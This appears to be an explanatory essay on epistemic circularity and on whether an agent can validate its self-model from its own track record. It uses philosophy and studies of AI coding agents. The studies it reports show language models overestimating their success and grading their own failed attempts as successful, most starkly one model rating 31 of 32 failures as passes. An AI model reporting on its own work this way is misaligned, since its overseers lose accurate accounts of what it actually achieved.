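# Can an agent validate its model of itself by testing its own past predictions?

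## What a self-model is and how its predictions can be checked

A self-model is whatever in an agent, whether a person or a piece of software, generates its expectations about its own behaviour, abilities or inner states. Psychologists sometimes use the term more narrowly, for what *Remembering what you did* (Mazor, Seghezzi and Manohar, 2026) calls "a simplified schema of one's own cognition". The broad sense also covers a loose mix of habits and impressions, if that is what generates the expectations.

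A self-model can be wrong, and the natural way to check it is to compare what the agent expected of itself with what happened. But the agent usually makes this comparison with the same faculties it is testing. It formed the expectation, it remembers what it expected, and it judges how things turned out. Philosophers have worried since Descartes about using a source of belief to support its own reliability. His critics objected that he relied on clear and distinct perception to defend it. Psychologists, and more recently researchers on language models, have run experiments that are relevant to this problem.

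*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with a software engineer who is thinking of giving a fault in an authentication service to a coding agent, a program built on a language model that edits files and runs commands. She first asks how likely the agent is to succeed. The estimate is 72% before coding begins, 78% partway through and 92% for the finished patch. A further reviewer, instructed to look for problems, still gives 85%, but the patch fails.

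Across 100 code repairs, reviewing agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex estimated an average 73% chance of success, but 35% of the patches worked, and the gap was not due to bad luck. Each estimate came from a separate agent running on the same model as the agent that did the repair, so the "self" here is the shared model rather than one continuous worker. Suppose such an agent, or a human programmer in the same job, continues like this for a year and then asks whether its view of its own abilities is sound. What evidence could it check, and what would that evidence settle?

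The 72% is a self-prediction, a statement an agent makes in advance about its own later behaviour or performance. The 92% is only a self-report, because it concerns work already finished. A self-report is any statement an agent makes about itself, including about its present inner states. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) similarly distinguishes "in-advance" from "after-the-fact" confidence. The outcome is what happened, here the failure of the patch. A track record is a source's past predictions together with verdicts on whether they were right.

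### What an agent can predict about itself

An agent can predict what it will do, how well it will do it, or what will happen inside it. The outcomes needed to check these predictions get harder to obtain in that order.

Behaviour is the easy case. If a programmer predicts that she will open the configuration file first, anyone watching can see whether she does.

Checking a prediction about performance requires a standard of success and someone or something to apply it, such as a test suite, an examiner or a customer. The prediction also depends on judging the task correctly. A programmer may know exactly how good she is and still misjudge how hard a bug is to fix, so one wrong forecast of success does not show that her self-model is wrong.

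There is no way to check a prediction about an inner state, such as that a film will bore you, or at least none that everyone accepts. Mazor and colleagues point out that people remember past feelings badly. In their example, a viewer cannot recall how bored he was but does recall staring at the ceiling, which they treat as an objective sign of boredom. The inference is reasonable, but the staring is still only a behavioural proxy for boredom, and people stare at ceilings for other reasons.

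### The four links of a test

In a test of a self-model, the agent makes a prediction, something keeps a record of it, something establishes the outcome, and something scores the prediction against the outcome. The agent's own faculties can be involved in all four steps.

A prediction tests an agent's self-model only if the agent uses that model to make it. An outsider can control when the agent makes the prediction, which matters because a "prediction" may otherwise be a report on work already done. Barkan and colleagues wanted models to estimate their chances on short programming tasks before attempting them. Some of these models reason at length out of sight before they answer, and could have solved the whole task in that time, so the researchers set the allowance for hidden reasoning to zero. Kaddour and colleagues addressed the same problem by letting the forecasting agent read the code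 but not run or change it.

Checking a past prediction also requires a record of it, which is easier to overlook. A person who asks herself what she expected last March is relying on memory, and Mazor and colleagues argue that memory for one's own actions is partly a reconstruction from the self-model. In their example, a man looking for his keys vaguely remembers seeing them in the bedroom but thinks of himself as someone who leaves them in the kitchen, and what he "remembers" is a compromise between the two. In one experiment they describe, people took an intelligence test and tried to recall their answers months later. They remembered their answers as more accurate than they had been, and even recalled giving correct answers to questions they had never seen.

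The self-model shapes the memories that inform it, and Mazor and colleagues say this circle can sustain a bias. They offer their account as a framework that fits the existing evidence, which is limited. None of the 617 studies in a recent meta-analysis of memory for past episodes measured whether participants could remember their own actions or decisions. Still, anyone who checks a self-model against unaided memory may be relying partly on memories that the self-model shaped.

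A dated note avoids most of this, and software can log everything, but a log still needs rules for missing or unreadable predictions. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small language model give a number at each step of a task for its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. When the number was missing or garbled, the software entered a neutral 50%. On a simulated shopping task, the untrained model produced a usable number in only 8% of samples, so most of the recorded values were the default.

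An agent's judgement can distort the check most when the agent decides whether it succeeded. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, tested small language models on command-line tasks, each with an automatic checker. On one task, the model Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 18% chance of success. It then made 32 attempts, and the checker passed one. When asked to judge the same attempts, the model rated 31 of them successful.

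In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 experienced programmers through 246 tasks. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools. The programmers forecast that the tools would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated a cut of 20%. The measured effect was a 19% increase. That figure came from the programmers' own reports of how long each task took, which the researchers supplemented with screen recordings, so data the programmers supplied contradicted their beliefs about their own speed. No programmer could have detected the effect from a single task, because it only appears when tasks done with the tools are compared with tasks done without them.

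The 19% figure describes early-2025 tools and should not be generalised beyond them. In a later round, METR (2026), which ran the trial, estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. METR (2025) had already thought the more reliable lesson of the original trial was that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI".

A forecast's score depends on who judges the outcomes. One common measure, the Brier score, is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with success coded as 1 and failure as 0; lower is better. If Qwen's forecast of 18% is treated as a forecast for each of the 32 attempts, each success has a squared error of (0.18 − 1)², about 0.67, and each failure has one of (0.18 − 0)², about 0.03. The forecast scores about 0.05 on the checker's verdicts, which is very good, but about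 0.65 on the model's own verdicts, which is very poor.

The agent can also change its score by influencing which cases count. A programmer may drop a failed job from her tally because the instructions were unclear, or never record the jobs she was unsure about. METR had a similar problem in its later round, and warned that the real speedup could be much higher among the developers who opted out of the experiment and the tasks that developers left out of it.

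### Three arrangements

These links can fit together in different ways, and much of the disagreement about self-validation depends on which arrangement people have in mind.

The crudest check is to ask the agent whether it is reliable, which yields only a self-report, with no record or outcome to compare it with. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts that Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, compared this to asking a man whether he is honest. He would say yes whether or not he was. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, calls the procedure self-verification and imagines a visitor to an island of knights, who answer correctly, knaves, who answer incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. Knights and knaves would both say yes if the visitor asked whether they were knights.

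Two language models provide a real example on another of the tasks that Suvarna and colleagues used. Qwen3.5-9B and the much stronger GLM-5.2 each predicted an 88% chance of success, so nobody could have distinguished them by their predictions alone. GLM-5.2 then solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

Self-scoring, in which the agent judges for itself which of its past predictions came true, is more respectable because it at least produces a track record. But if the agent uses the same judgement to make and score the predictions, the record may only repeat its original confidence. Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a doctor who has evidence that his diagnoses are unreliable. He reviews them, counts each one as correct because he feels confident of it, and concludes from the resulting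 record that he was reliable after all.

Asking the agent and self-scoring both look circular because the support for trusting a source comes from that same source. Alston (1986) called this "epistemic circularity". It differs from logical circularity because the claim "I am reliable" need not be among the premises. The premises are particular verdicts ("I was right on Monday", "I was right on Tuesday"), and the circularity arises because the agent relies on the source in question to accept them.

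Self-flattery is not quite the right description of self-scoring, though the doctor's case can suggest it. Qwen's forecast of 18% was too high, since it passed once in 32 attempts, but self-scoring would have made the forecast look far too low. An agent that used those self-scores to correct itself would have replaced a roughly sound expectation with an absurd one.

Under outside scoring, something other than the agent keeps the record, establishes the outcome and calculates the score. Kaddour and colleagues judged each patch with tests that the forecasting agents could not see. Hathidara scored the agent's confidence at each step against whether the whole attempt succeeded. The agent contributes only the prediction, which seems to avoid the circularity of an agent checking itself.

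Outside scoring lets an engineer decide whether to trust a coding agent. If the agent is to validate its own self-model, though, the last step still depends on its own judgement, because it has to understand the scores, remember them, and see that they bear on the next task. Barkan and colleagues offered models a run of nine paid programming contracts, chosen so that each model could do about half, and told them after each one they accepted whether they had succeeded. By the end, every model still expected to succeed on more than half, despite having an accurate record of its results in front of it.

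### What it would mean for an owner to find its self-model false

The man with the lost keys in Mazor and colleagues' example eventually finds them in his coat. He had not expected that of himself, and he now thinks of himself as someone who sometimes leaves keys in his coat. This is about the simplest way an owner can falsify a self-model. His expectation was definite enough to fail, he recognised the failure, and he attributed it to an error in his picture of himself rather than to, say, a flatmate moving the keys.

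Each of those steps can go wrong, and nobody can consistently hold a prediction while also believing that this very prediction is wrong. The philosopher Roy Sorensen defined an anti-expert about a claim as someone who either believes it when it is false or fails to believe it when it is true. Suppose a programmer believes that she will finish on time and knows that she believes it. If she also believed that she was an anti-expert on the matter, she would have to conclude that she will not finish on time, which contradicts her prediction.

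Time gives the owner a way out, because she can later say that her prediction on Monday was wrong. Two other philosophers, Egan and Elga, recommend something like this: a person should conclude from the evidence that she *has been* an anti-expert, and revise her beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if she blames only her earlier self, this gives her no reason to change what she thinks now. The objection seems right unless she also assumes that whatever misled her on Monday is still at work. She needs that premise to get from Monday's failure to a lower forecast for Friday, and it is itself a claim about how she works.

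To falsify its self-model, an agent must accept that an earlier self-prediction failed, trace the failure to the self-model, and change what it now expects of itself. There are four positions on whether an agent can do this on its own authority and whether passing such tests could ever validate its self-model. One is that no source can establish its own reliability, so an agent's review of its own predictions cannot give it a reason to trust its self-model. Another is that circular support can be legitimate, because an agent may rely on a faculty without first proving it sound. People who study forecasting tend to think that people can judge a self-model against recorded outcomes, as they would any other forecaster, for instance by its calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Some philosophers reject the comparison with forecasting because, they argue,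 agents decide what they will do rather than predict it.

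## The view that a source cannot establish its own reliability

When Thomas Reid wrote about asking a man whether he is honest, he was criticizing philosophers who tried to prove by reasoning that human reasoning is sound. In the passage Barnett quotes, Reid argues that any such proof relies on our faculties and so assumes the truthfulness it is meant to prove. Reid was not a sceptic. He thought that people may trust their faculties from the start, and that trying to prove them trustworthy by using those same faculties is a waste of effort.

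In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein applies this view to memory. A man is unsure whether he remembers a train's departure time correctly, so he pictures the timetable page. If there is no way to test his memory of the page, Wittgenstein argues, it cannot confirm the time he remembers. He compares the man to someone who buys several copies of the same morning paper to check that its news is true. The paper may be accurate, but a second copy gives no further reason to think so. Similarly, people who hold this view claim that an agent gains no reason to trust its self-model by consulting it again, even if the self-model is accurate.

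### Ten days with a fuel gauge

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel turned this thought into an argument with a story about a driver called Roxanne. Her fuel gauge works well, but she has no reason to think either that it does or that it doesn't. She cannot see into the tank or remember when she last filled it.

On Day One the gauge reads "full". Roxanne believes on that basis that the tank is full, and from the reading and this belief she infers that the gauge was right. On Day Two the needle points to a quarter, so she believes that the tank is a quarter full and again counts the gauge as right. In Barnett's version she continues until the end of Day Ten, when she has counted ten correct readings and no errors, and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

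Philosophers widely agree that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge, but her mistake is hard to identify. Looking at a dial is a good way to find out what it reads. If it reads full and the tank is full, the reading is correct. Ten correct readings out of ten would normally be decent evidence that a gauge is reliable.

Real drivers are in a better position than Roxanne because, as Bondy points out in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, they can independently check that the needle sinks as they drive and rises when they fill up. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, removes this check by having Roxanne's brother drive the car or add fuel each day before she looks, so that the readings follow no pattern she could use. He also shows that the problem remains even without generalising from ten cases. If Roxanne knew that the gauge was either always right or always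 wrong, a single look on Day One would let her "prove" that it was always right.

### Asking a knight whether he is a knight

Barnett compares Roxanne with Raymond, who visits the island of knights, knaves and fools. Raymond asks an islander whether he is a knight, hears "yes" and believes him. His procedure is better than Roxanne's in one respect, though it looks even lazier than her ten days. Fools answer at random, so the islander might have said no, and his "yes" therefore carries some information, whereas Roxanne's list would have come out perfect whatever the gauge read.

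The strength of an islander's claim to be a knight, as evidence that he is one, depends on who lives on the island. Suppose that of 100 islanders, 50 are knights, who always tell the truth, and 50 are fools, who answer at random. All 50 knights and about 25 of the fools will claim to be knights, so someone who makes the claim is a knight with a probability of 50/75, or two thirds. The same man's statement is better evidence about a neighbour. If he says that his neighbour is a knight, and the neighbour was equally likely to be a knight or a fool, the probability that the neighbour is a knight rises to three quarters. His claim about himself is weaker evidence because a fool who is wrong about himself always claims to be a knight, whereas a fool who is wrong about his neighbour can err in either direction.

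Even this modest gain can vanish if the islander might be a knave. If he is equally likely to be a knight, a knave or a fool, a "yes" raises the chance that he is a knight from one third to two fifths, and raises the chance that he is a knave by the same amount. Raymond should still expect the man's next answer to be right half the time. In this setup, a "yes" makes the man more credible only if Raymond already thinks he is more likely to be a knight than a knave. This is awkward for Descartes, who worried that a demon had designed his faculties to mislead him, because a faculty designed that way would also lead him to judge it reliable.

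### A programmer who grades herself

Suppose a programmer grades her own predictions using only her memory and judgement. On Monday she expects to fix a bug by the evening. On Tuesday she remembers the prediction, looks over the code, judges that the fix works and counts the prediction as correct. After ten jobs she concludes that she has a good idea of what she can do. Her judgement of finished code corresponds to the fuel gauge, since it is her only source of information about whether the code works.

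The parallel is inexact because Roxanne treats each day's gauge reading as both the claim and its confirmation, while the programmer makes a forecast on Monday and reaches a verdict on Tuesday, and the two can disagree. They disagreed badly for the Qwen model that Suvarna and colleagues tested, which predicted it would fail and then judged nearly all its own attempts successful. But nothing in the model's review of its work could have shown that its verdicts were wrong.

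Self-grading therefore does test whether an agent's expectations agree with its later opinions. It becomes Roxanne's procedure when the agent takes that agreement as evidence that the opinions are true. Memory raises the same difficulty. If the programmer has only her memory of Monday's forecast, she cannot detect errors in that memory when she reviews the forecast.

A track record need not be circular, and Bondy notes that most outside philosophy are not. Roxanne could check the gauge with a dipstick, and the programmer could run a test suite written by someone else. Titelbaum fairly complains that critics of bootstrapping ask for "independent" checks without explaining what makes a check independent. Rereading the code the next morning is a separate check, but it relies on the same judgement, so it is closer to checking a newspaper against a second copy than to using a dipstick.

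### What exactly is wrong with it

Five years before Vogel published his story, Richard Fumerton had blamed reliabilism for allowing this kind of reasoning. Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. It is a form of externalism, the view that what justifies a belief can lie outside anything the believer is aware of. Roxanne's gauge, eyesight and habit of generalising are all reliable, so reliabilism seems to imply that every belief she forms is justified, including her conclusion that the gauge is reliable. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Fumerton calls using memory to justify memory, or perception to justify perception, "blatant, indeed pathetic, circularity", and concludes that externalism is false.

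This diagnosis identifies a theory that permits the procedure but doesn't explain what is wrong with the procedure, and some reliabilists, including William Alston, have accepted the result. The problem also extends beyond externalism. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that it arises for every theory on which a source can give you knowledge before you know that the source is reliable, including theories that make knowledge depend on a person's evidence.

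Bondy objects to self-certification on grounds that even a reliabilist could accept. Crystal-ball gazers and tea-leaf readers can use Roxanne's procedure to compile perfect track records for their methods, just as people with good eyesight can. Because such bad sources are common, trusting a source on the basis of a record checked only by using that source often leads to false conclusions, which makes the method unreliable even when the source happens to be good. Hilary Kornblith had imagined a Roxanne with an unconscious knack for using the argument only on good sources, so that her conclusions would be reliable. Bondy grants that her belief would be justified but credits her knack rather than the argument, just as Wayne Gretzky's skill would explain his playing well with a bad hockey stick.

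Bondy's argument depends on how common bad sources are, but he gives examples rather than a count. Some evidence supports him in the case of agents judging their own work. The reviewing agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested greatly overestimated the chance that a patch worked. A record that such agents certified for themselves would be very weak evidence of their reliability.

#### Knowing first that the source is reliable

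Cohen discusses the "KR principle", that a source can give a person knowledge only if the person knows that the source is reliable. On Day One, Roxanne does not know that her gauge is reliable. On this principle, she therefore does not know that the tank is full, and she has nothing to put on her list.

As worded, though, the principle does not require Roxanne to know about the gauge beforehand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses coherentists, who think that knowledge arises across a whole set of beliefs once they fit together well enough. A coherentist could allow Roxanne to gain her knowledge of the fuel and the gauge together at the end of Day Ten, by the same steps she took before. To rule that out, the principle has to require that she know about the gauge first.

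That stricter rule is hard to accept because it would also apply to people's eyesight. *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* (Van Cleve 2015) retells Roxanne's story with coloured cards. A card looks red, so you believe that it is red and conclude that it is the colour it looks. After enough cards, you decide that your colour vision is reliable. If you had to know this before trusting your vision about a single card, and could learn it only by looking at things, you could never trust your vision at all.

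Cohen argues that you can have some reason to trust your colour vision before you have looked at anything. Suppose that a card looks red. By ordinary standards of inference, you can provisionally conclude that it is red. So if a card looks red, it is red, and you can reason the same way about other cards and colours. Van Cleve objects that the experience of a card's looking red is what justifies the belief that it is red, and someone who merely supposes that a card looks red is not having that experience. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, objects instead that requiring people to know about a source before they can gain knowledge from it over-intellectualises knowledge. This objection has some force, since a small child can see that the cat is on the mat without any view about the reliability of eyesight.

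These problems are less serious for the programmer. Nobody can check perception as a whole without relying on it, but she can check her judgement of finished code against test results. It is reasonable to ask her to do that before she uses her judgement to grade her forecasts. She would still have to trust her eyes when she read the results, and the defenders of circular support begin their argument there.

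#### Believing in a bad source just as readily

Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick developed accounts of knowledge that require it to be "sensitive", meaning that you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. On these accounts, Roxanne does not know that her gauge is reliable, because she would have ended Day Ten with the same confidence in it if it had always read a quarter of a tank too high. A credulous listener likewise does not know that Reid's man is honest, since the listener would have believed him either way. The result is less clear if the gauge would have failed at random, since jumbled readings might have revealed the fault.

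Vogel himself had already raised a serious objection in 1987. Much of what people know by induction is not sensitive. If you leave a pat of butter in a parked car on a hot afternoon, you know by evening, without looking, that it has melted. Had it somehow stayed solid, you would still believe that it had melted. So insensitivity alone cannot be what is wrong with Roxanne's belief, because your belief about the butter is also insensitive and yet is knowledge.

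The objection refutes sensitivity as a general requirement on knowledge, but it does not justify Roxanne's conclusion about the gauge. Your belief about the butter rests on earlier occasions when people looked at butter in the heat and could have found it hard. Roxanne's conclusion rests on ten comparisons, none of which could have shown the gauge to be wrong. Her way of collecting evidence is flawed regardless of what she would have believed if the gauge were faulty.

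Bondy draws a similar line between the two cases. He proposes that grounds can justify a belief only if it is not unreasonable to think that the belief would be true in most similar situations where a person had those grounds. The belief that butter left in a hot car has melted meets this condition, because such butter nearly always melts. The belief that a source is reliable does not meet it when the only grounds are a record the source certified itself, because many sources with such records are unreliable.

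#### An investigation that cannot lose

Titelbaum gives an exact account of the fault in the way Roxanne collects evidence. An investigation of a claim is "no-lose", in his sense, when it meets three conditions:

1. At the start, the investigator has no justification for the claim.
2. She knows in advance that she will not end up with justification for denying it.
3. She knows in advance that if the claim is true, she will end up with justification for believing it.

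He argues that a correct theory of justification should allow no such investigation, setting aside a few special cases such as memory loss. The idea is related to Karl Popper's demand that a theory be refutable before anyone can claim to have tested it.

His illustration is a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell tales of his conquests, true ones if the rumour is true and convincing inventions if it is false, and knows that the jester will obey. The rumour is in fact true, and so is every tale the king hears that evening. It would be absurd for the king to think that the tales had confirmed the rumour, since his order guaranteed that he would hear such tales even if it were false.

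The conditions concern what the investigator knows beforehand, so Titelbaum does not have to work out what would have happened with a faulty gauge. The butter example is not a problem for him either, since before the afternoon began you already had good reason to expect the butter to melt. Vogel had doubted that anything is wrong with a check that can only come out one way, because the process by which I know I am conscious could never return the answer "no". Titelbaum replies that whenever this process is available to me, I already have justification for believing I am conscious, so the first condition fails.

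Titelbaum suggests, without claiming a full proof, that anyone who wants to avoid both scepticism and no-lose investigations must give up either externalism or "closure", the principle that people have justification for whatever follows from what they justifiably believe. His account does not explain why Raymond should not simply believe the islander's "yes". The islander could have answered "no", which would have shown that he was a fool, so Raymond's investigation could have gone against the claim.

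### Barnett's argument

Barnett thinks that Roxanne and Raymond make the same mistake. He gets there by laying out what follows if Roxanne did nothing wrong on the first morning:

1. On Day One, Roxanne has justification for believing that the tank is full.
2. If so, she has justification for believing that the gauge was right on Day One.
3. If so, she has justification for believing that it made no errors in ten days.
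4. If so, she has justification for believing that it is reliable.
5. Therefore, she has justification for believing that it is reliable.

Anyone who finds the conclusion unacceptable has to reject one of the four steps before it.

There is a respectable precedent for blocking the inference in step 2. You cannot infer from a wall's redness that it is not a white wall under red light, because a white wall under red light would look the same. But step 2 requires only that Roxanne have justification from somewhere, whether or not she gets it by this inference. If she has none, she may properly believe that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, while remaining undecided about whether the reading is correct. Barnett finds it hard to see how that combination could be reasonable.

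Some philosophers are willing to accept something like it. In *A Relevant Alternatives Solution to the Bootstrapping and Self-Knowledge Problems*, Bradley (2014) argues for a theory of knowledge on which only some possibilities of error are relevant. Titelbaum sketches how such a theory could treat Roxanne. While she is judging the fuel level, the only relevant possibilities are ones in which the gauge and tank agree. When she asks about the gauge itself, mismatches become relevant and her grounds no longer suffice. This blocks the argument, but only by giving up closure, which leads back to the combination Barnett finds so odd.

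Small risks of error add up, which could undermine step 3, but Roxanne has only ten readings, so the total risk can still be small. If she is as sure of each reading as she would be with a gauge that is right 99.9% of the time, she should be about 99% sure that all ten are correct. The risk is greater in a book, whose author can have good grounds for every sentence and still doubt that the whole book is free of mistakes.

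She would have to accept that the gauge was right ten times in a row and still doubt its reliability to reject step 4. Barnett supposes that the gauge has five possible readings. If it pointed to one at random each day, the probability of its being right ten days in a row would be (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in 9.8 million. Someone with good reason to believe that all ten readings were correct would be perverse to attribute them to luck.

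Barnett rejects the remaining step, step 1. In his view, Roxanne should not have believed on Day One that the tank was full, because she had no reason to trust the gauge about fuel or anything else. Raymond makes the same mistake when he believes the islander. On this account, there is nothing specially wrong with using a source to assess itself. This diagnosis seems the best of them, because it covers both cases and does not depend on what would have happened with a different gauge.

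This view does not imply that people should ignore an unverified source. If you think a source is equally likely to be perfect or to be guessing between two answers, you should expect it to be right 75% of the time (½ × 100% + ½ × 50%). Barnett calls this the source's expected reliability, and in ordinary cases it is also how confident you should be in what the source tells you. If you keep to 75% confidence in each answer, you can ask the source question after question without coming to think it more reliable. Its record starts to make it look more reliable than it should only when your confidence in the answers exceeds 75%.

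This matters even for sources that deserve trust. Charles, another of Barnett's characters, knows that his barometer is reliable but not whether it is right 95% of the time or always, and he thinks the two equally likely. He should be 97.5% confident in each reading. Instead he treats every reading as certain. After a hundred days he has listed a hundred readings as correct, and he concludes that the barometer is perfect. The KR principle does not rule out his reasoning, because he knew from the outset that the barometer was reliable.

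A competent programmer can do the same thing. Suppose outside tests have shown that she judges her own fixes correctly about 95% of the time. If she treats each new judgement as certain, then after a hundred jobs she will have recorded no misjudgements, when she should have expected about five. The tests justified her original trust in herself, but she has used that trust to create apparent evidence that she is more reliable than the tests showed.

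Barnett limits his argument to outside sources such as gauges and other people's word. He thinks people may be able to rely on their own perception, memory and reasoning without first having grounds to believe them reliable. If they can, his diagnosis gives no reason to object to using those faculties to check themselves. The argument then applies to a self-grading agent only to the extent that its predictions and verdicts resemble gauge readings. A forecast the programmer finds in last year's log closely resembles a gauge reading, and she can ask how often such forecasts come true, as she would with anyone's. Her present judgement that the code works is less like a reading, because she makes it with her own faculties rather than by consulting a source.

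## The view that circular support can be legitimate

A programmer who checks her judgement against a test suite still has to trust her eyes when she reads the results. William Alston argued in his 1986 paper on epistemic circularity that a person can use perception to show that perception is reliable, and that this circularity need not undermine her justification.

### A goldfinch outside the window

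Suppose you look out of the window and come to believe there is a goldfinch outside. Alston asks how anyone could tell whether you were right. The obvious way is to look. A camera could record the scene, but somebody would have to look at the photograph. Ecologists might someday be able to infer that a goldfinch was there, much as astronomers worked out Neptune's position before anyone had seen it, but their theory would also rest on observations. Alston calls a source of belief "basic" if any otherwise good argument for its reliability must use premises drawn from that source. He thinks it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic.

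He then takes the simplest argument of this kind, a tally of successes:

1. On one occasion an observer formed the perceptual belief that a goldfinch was outside, and a goldfinch was outside.
2. On another occasion an observer formed the perceptual belief that a tree was ahead, and a tree was ahead.
3. Across a large and carefully chosen sample of such cases, 97% of the beliefs were true.
4. Therefore, sense experience is a reliable source of belief.

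The first part of each entry is that the observer formed the belief, which we learn from what she tells us or, in our own case, from introspection and memory. The second is that the goldfinch was there, which we learn by looking. Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, point out that few critics object to the later steps, which only combine the two parts and generalise. The problem is relying on sight to establish that the goldfinch was there.

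The tally does not include the claim that perception is reliable, so the argument is not logically circular. Anyone who uses the argument does take perception to be reliable, but she may do so only "practically", as Alston puts it, by trusting her eyes without ever putting the thought into words.

Alston denies that she needs justification for trusting perception before she can accept that the goldfinch was there. If she did need it, such an argument could not give her any new justification. In his view, your belief that something is as it looks to you is justified unless you have overriding reasons against it.

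Alston defends this with a regress argument. If a critic insists that the bird's appearance is not enough, and that you must also be justified in believing that such appearances are a good guide, then by the same reasoning the appearance and that belief together are not enough either. You would need a further justified belief that the combination is a good guide, and so on without end. Alston asks why, if you may stop somewhere, you may not stop at the outset.

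Reliabilism leads to the same result more directly, because it requires only that eyesight and generalising from many cases be reliable. A person who notices the circularity may come to doubt the argument, but Alston thinks her doubts do not change how well the argument supports its conclusion.

### The crystal ball

In a 1993 passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Alston complained that this offers "a stone instead of bread". People who ask whether a source is reliable want to know which sources they can trust. But if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, a tally of its successes can equally show that it is.

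The encyclopedia calls the complaint puzzling, since Alston had granted that a tally can justify trust in perception, and suggests that "showing" has two senses. In one sense, you show something by having a good argument with justified premises, as people with good eyesight do. In the other, you show it to an audience by giving an argument they can accept, and an audience that doubts eyesight will doubt every entry in the tally. Lynch and Silva take the inability to persuade such an audience seriously. They compare it with being unable to defend your basic moral principles to anyone who challenges them, an inability that would matter a good deal to people who have to make decisions together.

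Alston had found another limit in 1986. Someone who wants "full reflective assurance" will ask what justifies each premise. To justify her belief about the goldfinch, she will cite the principle that appearances justify beliefs. Alston holds that this principle is true only if perception is reliable, so she must use the reliability of perception as a premise, which makes the argument logically circular. She can be justified in trusting her eyes without being able to justify every belief that her trust depends on. Wright (2008) similarly distinguishes complying with a norm for belief from being in a position to claim that one complies. He doubts that externalism answers the sceptic as easily as many philosophers suppose.

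In *Against Epistemic Circularity*, Bondy (2011) thinks that Alston should have rejected the argument altogether. Bondy borrows the philosopher Stephen Wykstra's principle that evidence entitles you to a claim only if you can reasonably think that things would have seemed different to you had the claim been false. For example, if a cold has taken away your sense of smell, the fact that the milk doesn't smell sour gives you no reason to think it is fresh. Bondy concludes that neither the gazer's tally nor the birdwatcher's supports anything, because both look equally good to the people who compile them.

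Delaplante and Alexander reply in a commentary on his paper that a demon who deceived all our senses would also leave everything looking the same. Wykstra's principle would then give us no reason to believe in goldfinches. They think the gazer's inductive reasoning is perfectly good and his mistake is to start from unjustified beliefs.

This reply defends perception as a whole, but it gives much weaker support to the programmer's judgement of finished code, which is not basic in Alston's sense. Most of a self-model is not basic either, since a colleague with a calendar can check, for example, whether the programmer finishes when she expects to. Within a self-model, introspection may be basic mainly for her present inner states.

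Suppose that she has no reason to doubt herself and reviews her forecasts from memory. On Alston's view, her tally can justify trust in her self-model, provided her memory and her judgement of code are in fact reliable. If customers have returned six of her last ten fixes, she has an overriding reason to doubt her verdicts and can no longer base her tally on them. An agent like Kaddour and colleagues' overconfident reviewers is an awkward case, because it might have met no evidence against itself. Its tally would still justify nothing, because its verdicts were unreliable, and it could not discover this from the tally.

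### Easy knowledge or none

The gazer's tally would be worthless from the start under the strengthened form of Cohen's principle, on which you must know that a source is reliable before it can give you any knowledge. But that rule leads to the problem of the criterion, which troubled the Pyrrhonian sceptics of antiquity. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, the problem arises from two claims:

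- You can know that a belief from a source is true only if you first know that the source is reliable.
- You can know that a source is reliable only if you first know that some of the beliefs it gives you are true.

If you use memory to confirm that sight is reliable, you need another source to confirm that memory is reliable. Since nobody has an endless supply of sources, you eventually return to one you have already used. The strict rule was meant to prevent epistemic circularity, but it leads to a logical circle in which each piece of knowledge has to come before the other.

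Van Cleve (2003) argues that externalism, together with the circular support it allows, is the only alternative to scepticism. On his view, knowledge is either easy or impossible, and most philosophers would surely choose easy knowledge over none. In *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*, Steup (2013) shows how much someone who rejects circular support would have to give up. You cannot argue that your memory is reliable without using your memory. If that makes the argument worthless, he says, you cannot give a good argument that your car is reliable either, presumably because you would be relying on your memory of it starting on past mornings.

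This is a powerful reason to accept circular support for memory and perception, but a weak one to accept it for a self-model. The programmer can know a great deal about her code while remaining undecided about her forecasts, and scepticism about one's own deadlines is easy to live with. If she has a specific reason to doubt those forecasts, Van Cleve's choice gives her no reason to set that doubt aside.

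Ernest Sosa, another defender of circular support, tries to make easy knowledge more acceptable by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Animal knowledge is reliably formed true belief. Reflective knowledge also requires a coherent view of one's own sources and how reliable they are. Steup (2019), in *Easy Knowledge, Circularity, and the Puzzle of Reliability Knowledge*, describes Sosa's solution as having two stages. A person first builds up animal knowledge by looking around. She then infers from it that perception is reliable, at which point her perceptual knowledge becomes reflective. Cohen and Van Cleve object that the reasoning is the same as before and just as easy. *Sosa's reflective knowledge* (2012) also argues against Sosa that the circularity is damaging.

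An agent can at least fail the demand for coherence. The Qwen model's low forecast does not fit its favourable verdicts on its own attempts, so reviewing that record should not produce reflective knowledge. A programmer with good judgement and no grounds for doubt could gain reflective knowledge by reviewing her record. But if six of her fixes had been returned, she would have to explain the returns or think less of her judgement before her beliefs were coherent again.

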